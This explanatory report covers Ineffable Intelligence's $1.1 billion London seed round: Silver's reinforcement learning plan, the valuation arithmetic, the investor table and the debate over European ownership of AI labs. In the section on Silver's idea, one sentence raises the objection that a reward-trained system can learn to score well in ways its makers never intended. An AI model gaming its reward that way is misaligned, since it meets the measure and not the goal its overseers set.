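# Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion seed round and Europe's place in frontier AI

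## What Ineffable Intelligence is and what it raised

Ineffable Intelligence is a London artificial intelligence company founded by David Silver, who led research on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. On 27 April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion in a seed round. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and it usually raises a few million dollars. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), by the company's law firm, Cooley, gives a valuation of $5.1 billion and describes the round as Europe's largest seed financing to date. Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners, led the round. The British state took small stakes through the British Business Bank, its economic development bank, and the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million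 venture fund for British AI companies that the government launched the same month.

Ineffable is a frontier AI lab, a company that tries to build the most capable general AI systems. American companies lead that field, Chinese companies are their main rivals, and Europe is trying to catch up. Whether this deal counts as catching up depends on factors outside the company, such as where the money came from and what competitors spend, and on what the investors bought, which is unusual.

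### The founder and the idea

Silver joined DeepMind around its start in 2010, having known one of its founders, Demis Hassabis, since university. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, writes that Silver was central to many of the lab's best-known results. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero later played Go, chess and shogi at superhuman strength, AlphaStar beat top players of the video game StarCraft II, and MuZero mastered games without knowing their rules in advance. Silver won the 2019 ACM Prize in Computing, and he headed DeepMind's reinforcement learning group when Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* profiled him. He is also a professor at University College London. Although he is a critic of language models, he co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Google's Gemini.

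Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system takes an action, usually in a game or a simulation, and receives a reward if the action helped it towards a goal. It then adjusts itself to take rewarding actions more often. After enough attempts, it can play well without anyone having shown it how. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then get some reinforcement learning, often with people rating their answers. Ineffable therefore shares the technique with the labs that build chatbots, but Silver wants to use it without pretraining on human writing or guidance from human judgement.

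Silver calls the result a superlearner, a system that would learn everything from its own experience, from basic motor skills to scientific discoveries, and nothing from human data. The case for it rests largely on Go. AlphaGo began by studying games that people had played, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounted. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's announcement of its investment, Huang and Lin write that this raised playing strength from roughly 3,700 to above 5,000 on the Elo scale, a gap at which the weaker player practically never wins. Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised the argument in a 2025 paper on what they call the era of experience. But a system that learns this way needs a reward, and there is no agreed way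 to score general intelligence as there is to score a game of Go. A system can also learn to score well in ways its makers never intended. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* raised this objection in April and called Silver's claim untested. His record is good evidence that the approach works in games with clear rules, but much weaker evidence that it would work elsewhere.

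### From registration to announcement

The company was registered slightly before Silver officially had a role in it. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and technology investor, set it up in November 2025, according to records from Companies House, the UK business register, reported by Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, CorpSignals' commercial digest of the register, gives the exact date as 19 November and lists an address in Altrincham, Cheshire, that the company shares with well over a thousand others.

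Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, after formally leaving DeepMind. A month later Rose stopped being a "person with significant control", the register's term for, roughly, anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. Rose left the board in July. A company spokesperson told Kahn that Rose is a friend who helped Silver get the company running and then became an adviser, and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder. Press reports that Silver founded the company in November 2025 simplify this history slightly.

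Kahn's first report, on 30 January, made the venture public. Ineffable was already recruiting researchers and seeking venture capital. On 17 February the *Financial Times* reported that Silver was raising about $1 billion, with Sequoia leading the round. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* gave the reported valuation as roughly $4 billion before the new money. Negotiations were continuing, and the terms could still have changed.

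Ineffable Intelligence's seed round, announced on 27 April, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Reuters named Nvidia and Google among the investors. The Next Web noted that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap at the time. Silver promised to give away everything he makes from his shares through Founders Pledge, a charity that takes such commitments from entrepreneurs. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* called this the biggest pledge in the charity's history and said it was likely to reach multiple billions, though that depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

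In September six senior recruits joined with the title of cofounder, and The Next Web noted that the company, by then ten months old, still had no product. Kahn, reporting on those hires, still used the April valuation, rounded to $5 billion. The company appears to have raised no more money by early December 2026. One of the six lists fundraising among her duties, so the company presumably expects to raise more eventually.

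### How a venture round works

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. It raises a fund from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and it usually keeps a yearly fee and a share of any profit. The limited partners don't choose the companies, and they can lose no more than they put in. When Sequoia buys shares in a London start-up, its own partners make the decision, but most of the gain or loss goes to the limited partners, who are rarely named in the announcement.

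In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them, and the money goes to the company, not the founder. A lead investor (Ineffable's round had two) negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in one of the largest sums. The other investors mostly accept those terms. A company that does well raises more money in later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. A late-stage round is a large investment in a company that is already growing, typically $100 million or more, and Ineffable raised eleven times that amount in its first round.

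The price of a round comes as a valuation, and there are two ways to quote one. The pre-money valuation is what the investors agree the company is worth before their cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds the cash. Ineffable's $5.1 billion is post-money, so:

- pre-money valuation: $5.1 billion − $1.1 billion = $4.0 billion
- the new investors' combined stake: $1.1 billion ÷ $5.1 billion = about 21.6%

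If Ineffable had 100 million shares before the round (an invented number), each would be worth $40 at the $4.0 billion pre-money valuation. The investors' $1.1 billion would buy 27.5 million new shares, or 21.6% of the new total of 127.5 million. A common mistake is to divide the cash by the pre-money valuation, which overstates the investors' stake as 27.5%.

In February, SiliconANGLE's *New AI startup Ineffable Intelligence reportedly raising $1B funding round* (2026) gave the valuation as $4 billion without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. Investors would have got a quarter of the company for their $1 billion if it was post-money, or a fifth if it was pre-money, as The Decoder reported. The April terms fit the pre-money figure almost exactly. Investors therefore kept about the same value for the company and put in an extra $100 million, even though the valuation in the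 headlines rose from $4 billion to $5.1 billion.

The 21.6% is an estimate that assumes the whole $1.1 billion bought new shares at a single price. CorpSignals lists three share issues, on 12 March, 7 April and 8 May 2026, but gives no prices. The venture firm Flying Fish, which according to Kahn invested first, may have paid less per share than later investors. If some of the money went in at a lower price, it bought more shares, and the true stake is somewhat above 21.6%. Rounding in the published figures could also move the estimate by about a percentage point either way.

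That leaves about 78% for Silver, the staff and anyone else who held shares before. The CorpSignals entry lists a single owner, presumably Silver, who is resident in the UK and has 75% or more. But the entry dates from early in the year, before any of the three share issues, so it doesn't show how the shares were split afterwards. Share percentages also don't settle who controls a company, since founders and investors can agree on unequal voting rights or vetoes.

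Ineffable's $5.1 billion valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares, not an amount anyone has paid. The round gave the company $1.1 billion to spend.

### Why a lab with nothing to sell needs so much

Venture investors normally fund a start-up in stages. They give it a little money at first, then more at a higher share price once it shows that somebody wants its product. This works badly for a lab like Ineffable, which has no customers to win in its first year and whose idea is about what happens at large scale. A failed small experiment would prove little, because Silver could fairly answer that it was too small. With no revenue, the lab also has to fund almost all its spending by selling shares.

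Much of that spending goes on computing power. A lab that builds on language models can start from a published one, but Ineffable has ruled this out because any such model is trained on human data. It has to generate its own experience instead, by having its system act in simulated worlds an enormous number of times, and each attempt uses chips and electricity. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that by June the company had signed up Google Cloud as its supplier, with Nvidia's latest processors.

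The other large cost is people. Few researchers have run reinforcement learning at this scale, and the companies that already employ them can pay very well. A high valuation can make hiring harder, because recruits to a start-up usually take part of their pay in shares, and shares that start out expensive have less room to rise. Fortune (2024) described AI start-ups torn between raising capital for computing and competing for a finite pool of talent. It quoted David Katz of the venture firm Radical Ventures, who said founders worry about failing to bring in a strong researcher before the valuation jumps. Ineffable did most of its publicly known senior hiring after its valuation reached $5.1 billion, so it had to offer either a lot of cash or a very persuasive case for its future. How it divides the money between salaries and chips is not public.

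Index Ventures' *The Superlearner*, a statement from one of the smaller backers, explains why investors agreed to the price by calling the deal "the ultimate people bet". Investors have reason to flatter a founder they've just funded, but the description seems right, because in April there was little else to value. The round also had precedents among other neolabs, recently founded frontier labs that are often led by veterans of Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Thinking Machines Lab, under OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised a $2 billion seed round months before it had anything to sell, and Safe Superintelligence, under OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Ineffable's round was a record for Europe but smaller than either of these American rounds.

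### What "Europe" means in the figures

Funding statistics usually still include the UK in Europe, although it left the European Union in 2020. Ineffable's record depends on this. The data firm PitchBook, which The Decoder cited in February, compared the London company with other European start-ups, and Reuters called the financing Europe's largest seed while describing the company as UK-based.

The distinction between Europe and the EU matters for any argument about catching up, because Ineffable's $1.1 billion counts toward Europe's total AI investment for 2026 but not the EU's. The UK and the EU also have separate AI policies and public funds, and the two public investors in this round belong to the British state. Within the EU, the French lab Mistral raised €105 million in its 2023 seed round, roughly a tenth of what Ineffable raised. In these comparisons, "European" refers to where the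 company receiving the money is based, regardless of where its investors come from.

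## Three readings of the deal

People disagree about what Ineffable's round means for Europe. Some take it as a sign that Europe is catching up with American and Chinese AI companies. Others see another case of American investors funding a European founder and taking the gains. British ministers, who put public money into the round, care more about Silver doing the work in Britain than about where the investors come from. Some people hold more than one of these views.

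### Europe is catching up

The day after the first reports of Silver's fundraising, Semafor's *European companies look to catch up in the AI race* (2026) paired it with that week's news that the French lab Mistral AI was making its first acquisition, the Paris company Koyeb. Semafor presented both as signs of European ambition and wrote that investors were racing to find competitors to the American and Chinese giants. It added that Europe remains far behind, with Mistral, its most valuable AI company, worth barely 2% of OpenAI.

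Koyeb runs other people's applications rather than building AI models. A developer who has written an AI application normally has to rent servers, install the software on them, watch the traffic and add machines when more users arrive. Koyeb's customers hand over the application and the platform does the rest, including shutting machines down when nobody is using them. The industry calls this serverless computing. Koyeb (2026) reported in its announcement of the sale that it was running tens of thousands of applications from ten locations around the world. It was still a very small company, with 13 employees according to Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* and $8.6 million raised in total according to Heim's *Mistral buys Paris-based Koyeb* in TechCrunch.

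A model developer has good reasons to want a company like Koyeb. It needs chips both to train models and to answer customers' requests, which is called inference. Most of a chip's cost is its purchase price, which the owner pays whether or not the chip is busy, so software that keeps chips busy lets a company sell more from the same hardware. Mistral expected Koyeb to help with this and with installing models on customers' own machines. Koyeb had also built the sandboxes that any company selling AI agents needs, which are sealed-off environments where an AI system can run code it has written without damaging anything else.

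Mistral had also started selling computing power, under the name Mistral Compute. According to Koyeb's announcement, the service was starting with 40 megawatts of data centre capacity and 18,000 Nvidia processors, with a $1.4 billion data centre investment in Sweden to follow. Few businesses can do much with processors alone, and Koyeb's platform makes them usable. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said buying Koyeb would help build "a true AI Cloud". The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* described the purchase as a bridge between making models and running them, two businesses that European observers usually discuss separately.

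In May, Mistral agreed to buy Emmi AI, which builds AI models of physical processes for engineers, according to *Mistral AI acquires Latvian-co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI* (2026), a notice from Latvia's investment agency, LIAA. In August, Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) set out plans for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030, 25 times the starting point. To pay for it, Mistral is asking large European companies to commit to buying computing power for several years, so that together they can support data centres that none could justify alone.

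Semafor's two events are less alike than the pairing suggests, because Mistral was an established company making an acquisition and Ineffable was a new one raising money. Mistral had annualized revenue of $400 million and a target of $1 billion for 2026. Its purchase of Koyeb, at an undisclosed price, moved 13 people from one Paris employer to another and by itself gave Europe neither a new lab nor new capital. Ineffable eventually raised more than a hundred times what Koyeb had raised in total. Mistral's progress will show up in its sales within a year or two, while Ineffable's depends on a research result that could take much longer or never come.

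The two companies also made opposite choices about depending on outside suppliers. Mistral bought Koyeb partly to rely less on outside cloud companies. Four months later, Ineffable chose Google Cloud as its supplier. Silver presumably had little choice, since building data centres would have taken years and used up much of the $1.1 billion. But if catching up means needing American companies less, only Mistral's choice counts as progress, and Mistral is still only partly independent. Its processors come from Nvidia, and the first outside model it added to its platform came from Z.ai, a Chinese lab.

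A better argument that Europe is catching up is that it had so little before. In January 2025 Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that the number of European start-ups that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google had fallen in a year from several to one, Mistral. The German and British contenders had struggled or stopped making major models. Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, a Mistral board member, said the company was "even more alone in Europe than it was before". Fifteen months later, Europe had another well-funded lab, which wasn't trying to build a better chatbot.

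That last part matters most to the optimists' case. A European company that copies the American leaders has to match years of spending on language models while they keep advancing. If Silver is right that learning from human data eventually runs out, much of that spending loses its value and a newcomer starts less far behind. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, makes a broader version of the argument in Mistral AI's policy paper on Europe, where he calls AI a chance "to not only catch up but to lead". For Ineffable, though, the argument depends on Silver's idea, which is untested. Going from one European contender to two also doesn't mean the gap is closing, since it can widen even while Europe improves.

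### Europe founds the companies and America owns them

Prosus, a technology group with investments in more than 100 companies, has made the fullest argument that Europe loses out. Its *State of AI in Europe*, a 2026 slide deck prepared with the data firm Dealroom, uses the slogan "Europe Grows Them. America Owns Them." In the executive summary, Prosus complains that Europe is "building great companies and then handing them to the US".

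According to Prosus, Europe and America start out about even. Each has about 325,000 people working in AI and founds roughly 900 venture-backed AI companies a year, and funding for the youngest companies is nearly equal. Europe falls behind when companies need larger sums, and the gap widens as the sums grow. American funds then step in, American firms turn the European inventions into big businesses, and the profits and long-term control go to America. Prosus also argues that Europe has enough money, but that European savings flow into America's largest technology companies and venture funds, which use the money to buy European start-ups and hire European researchers.

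This last claim somewhat weakens the slogan, because a venture firm's nationality is a poor guide to where its profits go. If European pension funds are limited partners in American venture firms, they receive part of the profit those firms make on a European start-up. Europe still loses something, since the American firm takes its cut and keeps its influence over the company.

Ineffable doesn't fit the diagnosis neatly, because Prosus locates the shortage in later rounds and Silver went to American investors for his first. One reply is that $1.1 billion is a late-stage sum whatever the company calls the round, and that European funds lack large cheques for companies of any age. The deck includes a smaller example, a Dutch company building world models (AI systems that learn to predict how an environment will behave). It had a $500 million offer from OpenAI and raised a $135 million seed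 round mainly from American investors. Prosus asks whether Europe is "destined to be an incubator for American giants". But it also lists Ineffable's round among Europe's largest seed rounds, on a slide that describes European AI as on the verge of a breakout, and reports that the net flow of AI workers from Europe to the US is at its lowest in a decade. Prosus is therefore optimistic about Europe's ability to start AI companies but doubts that it will keep ownership of them.

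The deck's main remedy is for European pension funds to put 3% of their assets into venture and growth investments, up from 0.12%. Prosus would benefit, because more pension money going into European start-ups would raise the value of the shares it holds and bring in buyers when it wants to sell. Sebastiaan Vaessen, one of the deck's contributors, is Prosus's head of strategy and also sits on Dealroom's board. None of this makes the diagnosis wrong, and Prosus would also face more competition for new deals. But the remedy needs closer checking than the deck gives it. One slide gives the pension funds' assets as €13 trillion and the amount released as €100 billion, but the change would release about €374 billion from assets of that size. The €100 billion figure fits assets of about €3.5 trillion, near the bottom of a range on another slide.

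Despite its optimism, Mistral shares the complaint. It argues in its policy paper that Europe loses its most promising companies to competing regions, and that a third of the EU's unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) have moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US. Lightspeed led Mistral's first funding round and later co-led Ineffable's.

People who take this view usually cite Google's purchase of DeepMind for £400 million in 2014. ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a Bloomberg column, tries to estimate what Britain gave up. Google's parent company was worth about $400 billion at the time and has added roughly $4 trillion since. If DeepMind accounts for 1% of the parent company's value today, it would be worth about $44 billion, some 80 times what Google paid, and would rank among the larger companies on the London stock market.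 The 1% is the columnist's illustration, not an estimate, but it shows that even a small contribution from DeepMind would make the sale price look low.

Control took much longer to move than ownership. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 5* (2024) recounts that DeepMind remained a separate entity within Google for years, until Google merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Demis Hassabis ran the merged lab from London, so for a while a British-led team controlled much of an American company's AI. That changed on 5 August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Hassabis was giving up the chief executive's job to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who takes over daily management, joined DeepMind before the sale but now works from Mountain View, California. Alphabet had every right to do this. The Bloomberg column makes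 the same point, and argues that where the top job is based matters because other senior jobs tend to gather around it.

No competition authority in the US, the EU or Britain examined Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, according to *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post attributes this to merger rules that depend largely on a target's revenue, which is very low at young AI companies. Ineffable has no revenue so far. The political mood has changed since 2014, however. By 2024, according to the AI Now Institute, technological sovereignty was a theme across the British political spectrum.

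DeepMind also shows what a rich American owner can do for a lab. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says the sale gave DeepMind the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic still lack, a parent with enormous profits. The Bloomberg column, despite its regret, concedes that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to sustain its research culture for so long. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years after the sale, and most of the work that made Silver famous also came after it. It is therefore misleading to compare the £400 million with DeepMind's value today as if Britain could have had all that value without Google's money.

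Another weakness in the comparison with Ineffable is that Google bought all of DeepMind, while Ineffable's new investors bought about a fifth of the company. Most of any gain would go to earlier shareholders, so "America takes the gains" is an overstatement for now. It could become more accurate, because Ineffable will presumably sell more shares to fund its research, and because venture funds eventually have to return money to their limited partners. They do that by selling their shares to another investor, selling the company, or listing it on a stock exchange. Few buyers could afford a successful Ineffable, and most of those are American. According to the Bloomberg column, even a listing in New York can draw a company's headquarters and senior staff there.

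### What matters is where the work is done

Liz Kendall was technology secretary when the UK government bought its stake. In the government's press release of 27 April, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, she said the investment would help ensure that Britain "isn't just an AI taker but an AI maker". Josephine Kant, who runs investments at the Sovereign AI Fund, said in the same release, "Ineffable is being built in the UK - and that matters." The release calls the company "anchored in Britain" but doesn't mention that American firms led the round.

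The omission is consistent with the policy. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech given the next day at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Kendall (2026) said that sovereignty over AI doesn't mean isolationism and that Britain would keep welcoming foreign investment. The aim was to reduce excessive dependence on others and become a partner they couldn't do without. In *Liz Kendall’s speech to London Tech Week* in June, she listed Ineffable among companies "backing Britain and growing in Britain", along with DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are all American or American-owned.

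Kendall's reasons for wanting an AI industry in Britain are partly economic and partly about power. When she launched the fund on 16 April, she said that AI makers have more control over the technology and get more of the benefits (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). In a later essay, *24 Months*, she gives the example of social media, complaining that making it safer for British children is much harder because none of the major platforms developed in Britain, so the government has to negotiate with companies whose headquarters and lawmakers are overseas. She also argues that a country unable to run and evaluate advanced AI on its own terms has handed part of its defence to somebody else.

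On this view, a lab in London is worth having whoever owns it, because it pays salaries and taxes in Britain, works under British law and trains people who may later start companies nearby. DeepMind's history supports this argument about as well as it supports Prosus's. A minister could reasonably say that Britain benefited from the sale to Google, since DeepMind employed researchers in London throughout twelve years of Google ownership, including Silver, who has now started a new lab in the same city.

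There is also a practical argument that no country can build advanced AI by itself. James Wise, chair of the Sovereign AI Fund and a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital, makes it in Anglofuturism's interview *James Wise*. The interview's introduction says that producing a single token, the small unit of text that a chatbot generates, takes 35 countries. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund's strategy, therefore proposes a "sovereign edge" rather than a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. Under this approach, public money would go to the few areas where British companies could lead, alongside private investors and on market terms.

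Ministers do care about ownership, however. In *24 Months*, Kendall writes, much as Prosus might, that earlier British technology companies "sold early, moved abroad" or lost to better-supported rivals, and that others received the returns. The fund's strategy says British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad, and that the fund exists to change this. Ineffable, the fund's best-known investment, is an awkward success by that standard because it relied on American lead investors. The government seems to want both British ownership and British jobs, but to settle for jobs when it can't afford ownership.

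#### What the public stake can secure

When announcing the investment, the government fund Sovereign AI (2026) said it was also supporting start-ups including Ineffable with visas and access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers. The fund offers companies up to ten free visas for research staff, with decisions within one working day, which could help a lab that has to recruit specialists from around the world. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* lists Ineffable among the fund's early recipients building on British infrastructure. Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,400 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips.

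But that machine has to serve many users, and its chips are two generations older than the Vera Rubin processors Ineffable is getting from Google. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) described the company as a London-based "anti-LLM" developer, meaning it is against building on large language models. Even if the company is independent of American ideas about AI, it still depends on American hardware. Public computing power may help with early experiments, but the lab's large-scale work will presumably run on Google's machines.

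The government's stake probably had little to do with keeping Silver in London. He had long worked there, his company was already there, and newspapers had reported most of the terms of the round two months before the fund launched. The government can still hope to influence later decisions, or to persuade other founders that Britain is a good place to start a lab, but that is a weaker claim than having kept this lab in Britain.

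The shares themselves give the state very little power. The fund hasn't disclosed how much it invested, but £10 million, the top of its usual range, would have bought about a quarter of one per cent of the company. Under British company law, a shareholder needs more than a quarter of the votes to block major changes alone. Smaller investors can negotiate special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale, but the public announcements mention none. They also mention no promise about where Ineffable will keep its headquarters, researchers or patents. Several other start-ups gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments in return for supercomputer time, but the announcements mention no such right for Ineffable. A private agreement could still contain any of these terms.

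If a foreign company tried to buy Ineffable, the government's main means of stopping it would be the National Security and Investment Act, a 2021 law that lets ministers review and block takeovers. The Act applies whether or not the state owns shares, but ministers can use it only on national security grounds, not simply because they expect a company to become valuable. Kendall's essay also proposes stronger tools for the Competition and Markets Authority, the British merger regulator, so that the next great company is "grown here, not swallowed early". Neither the Act nor these tools would stop a company from gradually hiring more people in California. Buyers sometimes make promises about where they will employ people. In 2016, the Japanese group SoftBank pledged to increase staff in Cambridge after buying the chip designer Arm. According to the Bloomberg column, such promises usually expire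 or leave room for fudging.

Kendall argued in an April speech that security now depends not just on where AI systems are built but also on how they operate and who ultimately controls them, according to Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*. Ineffable is building its system in Britain, but the system's operation depends on Google's data centres, and control of it depends on Silver's votes and unpublished agreements with investors. When PoliticsHome asked whether American technology companies could act independently of their own government in a dispute, an interviewee replied, "It's not clear," and a stake of a fraction of a per cent in Ineffable does not reduce that uncertainty.

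### The facts that divide them

This disagreement is partly about values. Someone who cares mainly about jobs in London will judge the deal differently from someone who cares about the returns on European savings. But much of the disagreement is about facts, several of which aren't obvious from the April announcement.

One open question is how much each investor contributed. The two American leads didn't necessarily supply most of the money, and Ineffable also had European and British backers. Prosus's slogan fits the deal badly if those backers supplied a large share, but well if they put in token sums, in which case the public stake is mostly symbolic.

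Even a clear answer would describe only one company, and its unusually famous founder, Silver, could probably have raised money almost anywhere. To show that Europe habitually hands its labs to American investors, Prosus needs to find the same pattern in companies whose founders had less choice. The optimists also need evidence from other labs, because one large round doesn't establish a trend.

The ministers' case depends on keeping the researchers, senior decisions and tax revenue in London, as well as the registered address. DeepMind kept most of these there for over a decade under American ownership, but its top job then moved to California. The ministers' argument depends more on whether Ineffable, whose founder still seems to hold most of the shares, is likely to do better than on who invested in April.

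It also matters whether a European fund could have led the round. If none was big enough, changing how pension funds invest might alter the outcome next time. If some were big enough but hesitated, or if Silver preferred Sequoia's contacts and reputation, more European capital wouldn't by itself have changed who led.

The final question is whether $1.1 billion is enough. Europe has a real contender if the money pays for a fair test of Silver's idea. But if competitors spend that much in weeks, Ineffable will soon have to raise far more, probably from the same American investors, who will then own a larger share of the company.

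## Whose money was in the April 2026 round

At least thirteen investors joined Ineffable's seed round, and only the British Business Bank has disclosed how much it invested. Tech.eu published the fullest list. Unlike the British Business Bank's list, it includes the Wellcome Trust, a London charity that funds health research. It also mentions unnamed "strategic angels", wealthy individuals who invest their own money and often bring contacts or advice.

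| Investor | Base | Kind | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital (lead) | Menlo Park, California | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners (lead) | Menlo Park, California | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
| Nvidia | Santa Clara, California | Chip designer | $250 million or more, by one report |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Technology company | Undisclosed |
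| BOND | San Francisco | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
| Flying Fish | Seattle | Small venture capital firm | Undisclosed, but its largest ever |
| Index Ventures | London and San Francisco | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
| DST Global | International | Technology investment firm | Undisclosed |
| EQT Ventures | Stockholm | Venture arm of the investment group EQT | Undisclosed |
| Evantic Capital | London | Venture capital firm | Undisclosed |
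| Wellcome Trust | London | Charitable foundation | Undisclosed |
| British Business Bank | Sheffield | State development bank | $20 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund | United Kingdom | State venture fund | Undisclosed, usually £1–10 million |

In February, Sifted's *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for ‘superhuman intelligence’ startup* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were all considering investing. Nvidia and Google invested, but Microsoft appears on none of the April lists of investors, and the reason isn't public.

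### American, European or neither

Six of the thirteen are plainly American. Muvija M, reporting for Reuters, described both leads as US firms, and *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, in The Information, places Sequoia in Menlo Park, Silicon Valley. The law firm Ashurst lists its client on the deal as Google itself, not one of its parent company's venture funds. BOND is slightly less obviously American, because Goodwin (2026), a law firm that acted for it, calls it a global investor, but it grew out of the Silicon Valley firm Kleiner Perkins and works mainly from San Francisco.

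Index Ventures could reasonably be counted as European or American. It started in Geneva in the 1990s, and its main offices are now in London and San Francisco. DST Global, which the Russian-born investor Yuri Milner founded, has offices in several countries, none of them obviously its home.

EQT Ventures is European, the venture arm of the Swedish group EQT. It doesn't seem to share the worry about American money. An EQT article on Europe's most valuable young companies lists the inflow of North American capital among the things going well for the region.

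Evantic has its office in Britain, but the case for counting it as British is much weaker when its money and connections are considered. Private Equity Wire's *Ex-Sequoia Partner nears $400m close for European Tech Fund Evantic Capital* gives London as its headquarters, and its founder, Matt Miller, lives and works there. Miller spent more than a decade as a partner at Sequoia and set up its European office, according to London Tech Week's *Matt Miller*, which describes Evantic as operating between Silicon Valley and Europe. Sequoia, one of the round's American leads, also invested in Evantic's fund.

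That makes six American investors, five European ones and two that fit neither group. The near-tie is misleading because the investors differ greatly in size. Lightspeed manages more than $40 billion, according to a separate release by Goodwin (2026), while Flying Fish manages less than $250 million. The British Business Bank and Nvidia also count as one investor each, although Nvidia may have paid more than twelve times as much.

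### What the known sums bought

The table compares each known or reported cheque with the $1.1 billion round and the $5.1 billion post-money valuation, again assuming that everyone paid the same price per share. The Sovereign AI Fund works in pounds, so the sum below converts its cheque at about $1.35 to the pound, the rate implied by UKTN's (2026) figure of £814 million for the round.

| Investor | Sum | Share of the round | Share of the company |
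|---|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank | $20 million | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Sovereign AI Fund, if it paid £10 million | $13.5 million | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Nvidia, if it paid $250 million | $250 million | 22.7% | 4.9% |
| Everyone else, on those figures | $816.5 million | 74.2% | 16.0% |
| All new investors | $1,100 million | 100% | 21.6% |

Only the Bank's figures are firm. The UK government says the Sovereign AI Fund's money was in addition to the Bank's. The fund may have invested more than its usual range, but only a far larger investment would have made public money a large part of the round. Matching Nvidia's reported contribution would have taken about £185 million, more than a third of the £500 million fund. On the figures in the table, the two public investors together supplied 3% of the round and own less than 0.7% of the company.

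The Nvidia figure is less certain. The Next Web reported that Nvidia's venture arm put in at least $250 million but gave no source for the number. Quartz (2026) repeated it and credited The Next Web, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. The Next Web also named Sequoia and Nvidia as the confirmed investors and left out Lightspeed, which suggests it had incomplete information. Nvidia could afford the sum, and the figure is plausible for a company whose processors Ineffable will use, but one unsourced report is weak evidence for it.

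Even so, American firms very probably supplied most of the money. If Nvidia did pay $250 million, the other five American investors needed to add just over $300 million between them to pass half of the round, a modest sum for a group that includes both leads and Google. If Nvidia paid much less, other investors must have paid more, most likely the leads.

The European total also has a rough upper limit. If Sequoia and Lightspeed each matched Nvidia's $250 million, everyone else supplied the remaining $350 million, or 32% of the round. Europeans could have supplied all of that only if Google, BOND and Flying Fish invested almost nothing and Index and DST Global both counted as European. The true European share was presumably well below 32%, unless the lead investors invested unusually little for leads.

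These percentages will also shrink when Ineffable sells new shares, unless the investors buy enough of them to maintain their stakes. If the next round sold a fifth of the company and the April investors bought none of it, the Bank's stake would fall from 0.39% to 0.31%, and the April investors' combined stake would fall from 21.6% to about 17%. Investors often negotiate a right to buy enough of each later round to keep their percentage. Doing so in a hypothetical $5 billion round would cost the Bank about $20 million more. The April investors together would need nearly $1.1 billion, about as much as they paid in April. Flying Fish, unlike Sequoia and Lightspeed, can't raise money on that scale.

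### How the investors got in

Flying Fish is unusual among these firms. It is small and ten years old, and Ineffable's round was worth more than four times the assets Flying Fish manages. Frank Chang, one of its managing directors, told the Seattle technology news site GeekWire that the firm was Ineffable's first investor.

It began in 2020 with Phaidra, a Seattle AI start-up whose founders included two former DeepMind engineers. Flying Fish was among its first investors and used the connection to meet other people from DeepMind. Flying Fish's partners flew to London repeatedly and hosted so many dinners for AI researchers that, according to Chang, founders compared invitations in a WhatsApp group for former DeepMind staff. Heather Gorham, then at Flying Fish, contacted Silver. She and Chang got to know him well and discussed strategy and recruitment for a possible company with him.

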